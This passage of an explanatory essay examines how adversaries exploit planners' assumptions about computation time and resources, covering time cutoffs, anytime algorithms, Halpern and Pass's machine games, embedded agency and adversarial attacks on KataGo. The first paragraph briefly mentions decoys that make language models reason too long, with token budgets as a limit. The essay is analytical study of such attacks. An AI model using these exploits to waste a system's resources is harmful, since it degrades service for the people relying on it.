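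Stopping at two seconds reduces the loss on the opponent's problem from 4 to 2 and leaves the gain of 3 on an ordinary problem unchanged. Thinking then improves the average result as long as the opponent sets fewer than 60% of the problems, compared with 43% without the limit.

The attack meets both conditions for an attack on a resource assumption, because the opponent can reuse a single hard problem and the corrected planner computes less than before. Decoys that make language models reason for too long work in much the same way. A token budget limits them as the two-second cutoff limits the planner, and it has the same drawback of cutting off work on some genuine problems that are worth solving. For example, a genuine problem that takes three seconds would have been worth +2, but the planner gives up after two seconds and loses 2.

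### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If a planner takes half a second to make the estimate before each second of thinking, it uses a third of its time deciding whether to think. It could first check whether the estimate is worth making, but that check also takes time, as would deciding whether to make the check, so the planner has to stop this chain at some point.

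Russell and Wefald's Othello program judges each computation as if it would be the last one before the move. This makes the estimates quick to compute, but it undervalues computations that are useful only in combination. If two computations together would reveal a better move but neither would alone, the program assigns each a value of zero and performs neither. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption doesn't hold in general.

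A fixed rule, such as "always think for two seconds", takes no time to apply because the designer has already done the metareasoning, based on the problems they expect. But an opponent who knows the rule can set problems that take slightly longer than two seconds, and the planner will spend two seconds on each without solving any. Varying the limit at random makes this attack harder, much as Orton found that varying one's moves makes preparation harder. However, the planner will then sometimes stop too soon or too late on problems that no adversary has set.

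Many planners use an anytime algorithm, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988. Such an algorithm has an answer ready whenever it has to stop, and usually improves the answer with more time. Alpha-beta search to increasing depths is one example. The planner also needs a fallback action in case it has to act before it has computed anything. A car might brake, for example, and a guard might stay put. An opponent can still slow the planner down, but the planner will then take a mediocre action instead of none.

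The designer of an anytime planner has to assume something about how quickly its answers improve. The designer may learn from records of ordinary problems that an answer rarely changes after the first second, but an opponent can then look for problems in which the early answer is stable and wrong. Monte Carlo tree search is also an anytime algorithm, because it can return a move after any number of visits. KataGo, which uses this search, often keeps a wrong answer in a ring position until one move before the capture.

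### Games that charge for computation

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015) describes machine games, in which each player chooses a program instead of a move. A player's payoff depends both on what the programs do and on the time, memory or other resources they use.

In one example, a single player receives a large number and has to decide whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Standard game theory leaves out the cost of computing, so under it the player should always work out the answer. If computing costs money, the player should decline when the number is so large that finding the answer costs more than the extra $1 for being correct.

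The same approach applies to the problem that takes two seconds or nine. Suppose the opponent gains whatever the planner loses, but setting a hard problem lowers the opponent's payoff by 1. The planner can think for up to two seconds or act at once. Each cell lists the planner's payoff first.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Think for up to two seconds | 3, −3 | −2, 1 |
| Act at once | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

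If the planner always thinks, the opponent sets hard problems. The planner then does better to act at once, which leaves the opponent no reason to set hard problems. Once the opponent stops, the planner has reason to think again. In equilibrium both players randomise, with the planner thinking 20% of the time and the opponent setting a hard problem 60% of the time. The planner's average payoff is then 0, the same as if it could not think at all.

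In a machine game, tossing a coin can also reduce a player's payoff, and then this equilibrium disappears. A player who randomises in equilibrium must do equally well with either choice, so it could avoid the penalty by always making the same one. But no pair of fixed choices is stable here, as the cycle above shows. Halpern and Pass give the example of rock-paper-scissors, which has no equilibrium if random play reduces the payoff more than fixed play does.

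In practice, machine games don't free a planner from the regress. The theory counts the resources used to run a program but not those used to choose it, so someone still has to find the right program beforehand. Orton objects that work on games with computational limits tends either to cover only toy problems or to produce answers that take too long to compute. Machine games are more useful to a designer deciding which uses of resources to count than to a program deciding when to stop.

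### Planners that leave themselves out

A planner can't weigh the resources its own computation uses unless its world model represents that computation, and most planners' models don't. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines this gap. It points out that theories of rational choice usually place the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and events in the world can change or damage the agent.

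The five-in-a-row programs of 1997 modelled stones, squares and an opponent who placed stones, but not the array that stored the board or the memory it took up. In such a model, a stone placed a million squares away is a wasted move, and no position in the game tree represents the program crashing. A program running on a processor a thousand times faster would have searched the tree more deeply and still rated the distant move as harmless.

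KataGo's model of Go contains the complete rules but no information about when KataGo's own network is unreliable. When KataGo searches, it predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, as if it were playing itself. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's mistakes.

A planner can't simply add a full model of itself, because that model would have to contain a model of the planner, which would need another inside it. Programs that simulate each other have the same problem. But a rough model can be enough. Before enlarging its board, a five-in-a-row program could multiply the new width by the new height and compare the result with the memory it has left. This single multiplication would let the program foresee the crash, though it would also need another way to store a board that didn't fit. The designer still has to know which quantity to track. A program that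 monitored only its memory would have had no warning of an opponent like Quinn's, which used almost no memory and slept for nine seconds.
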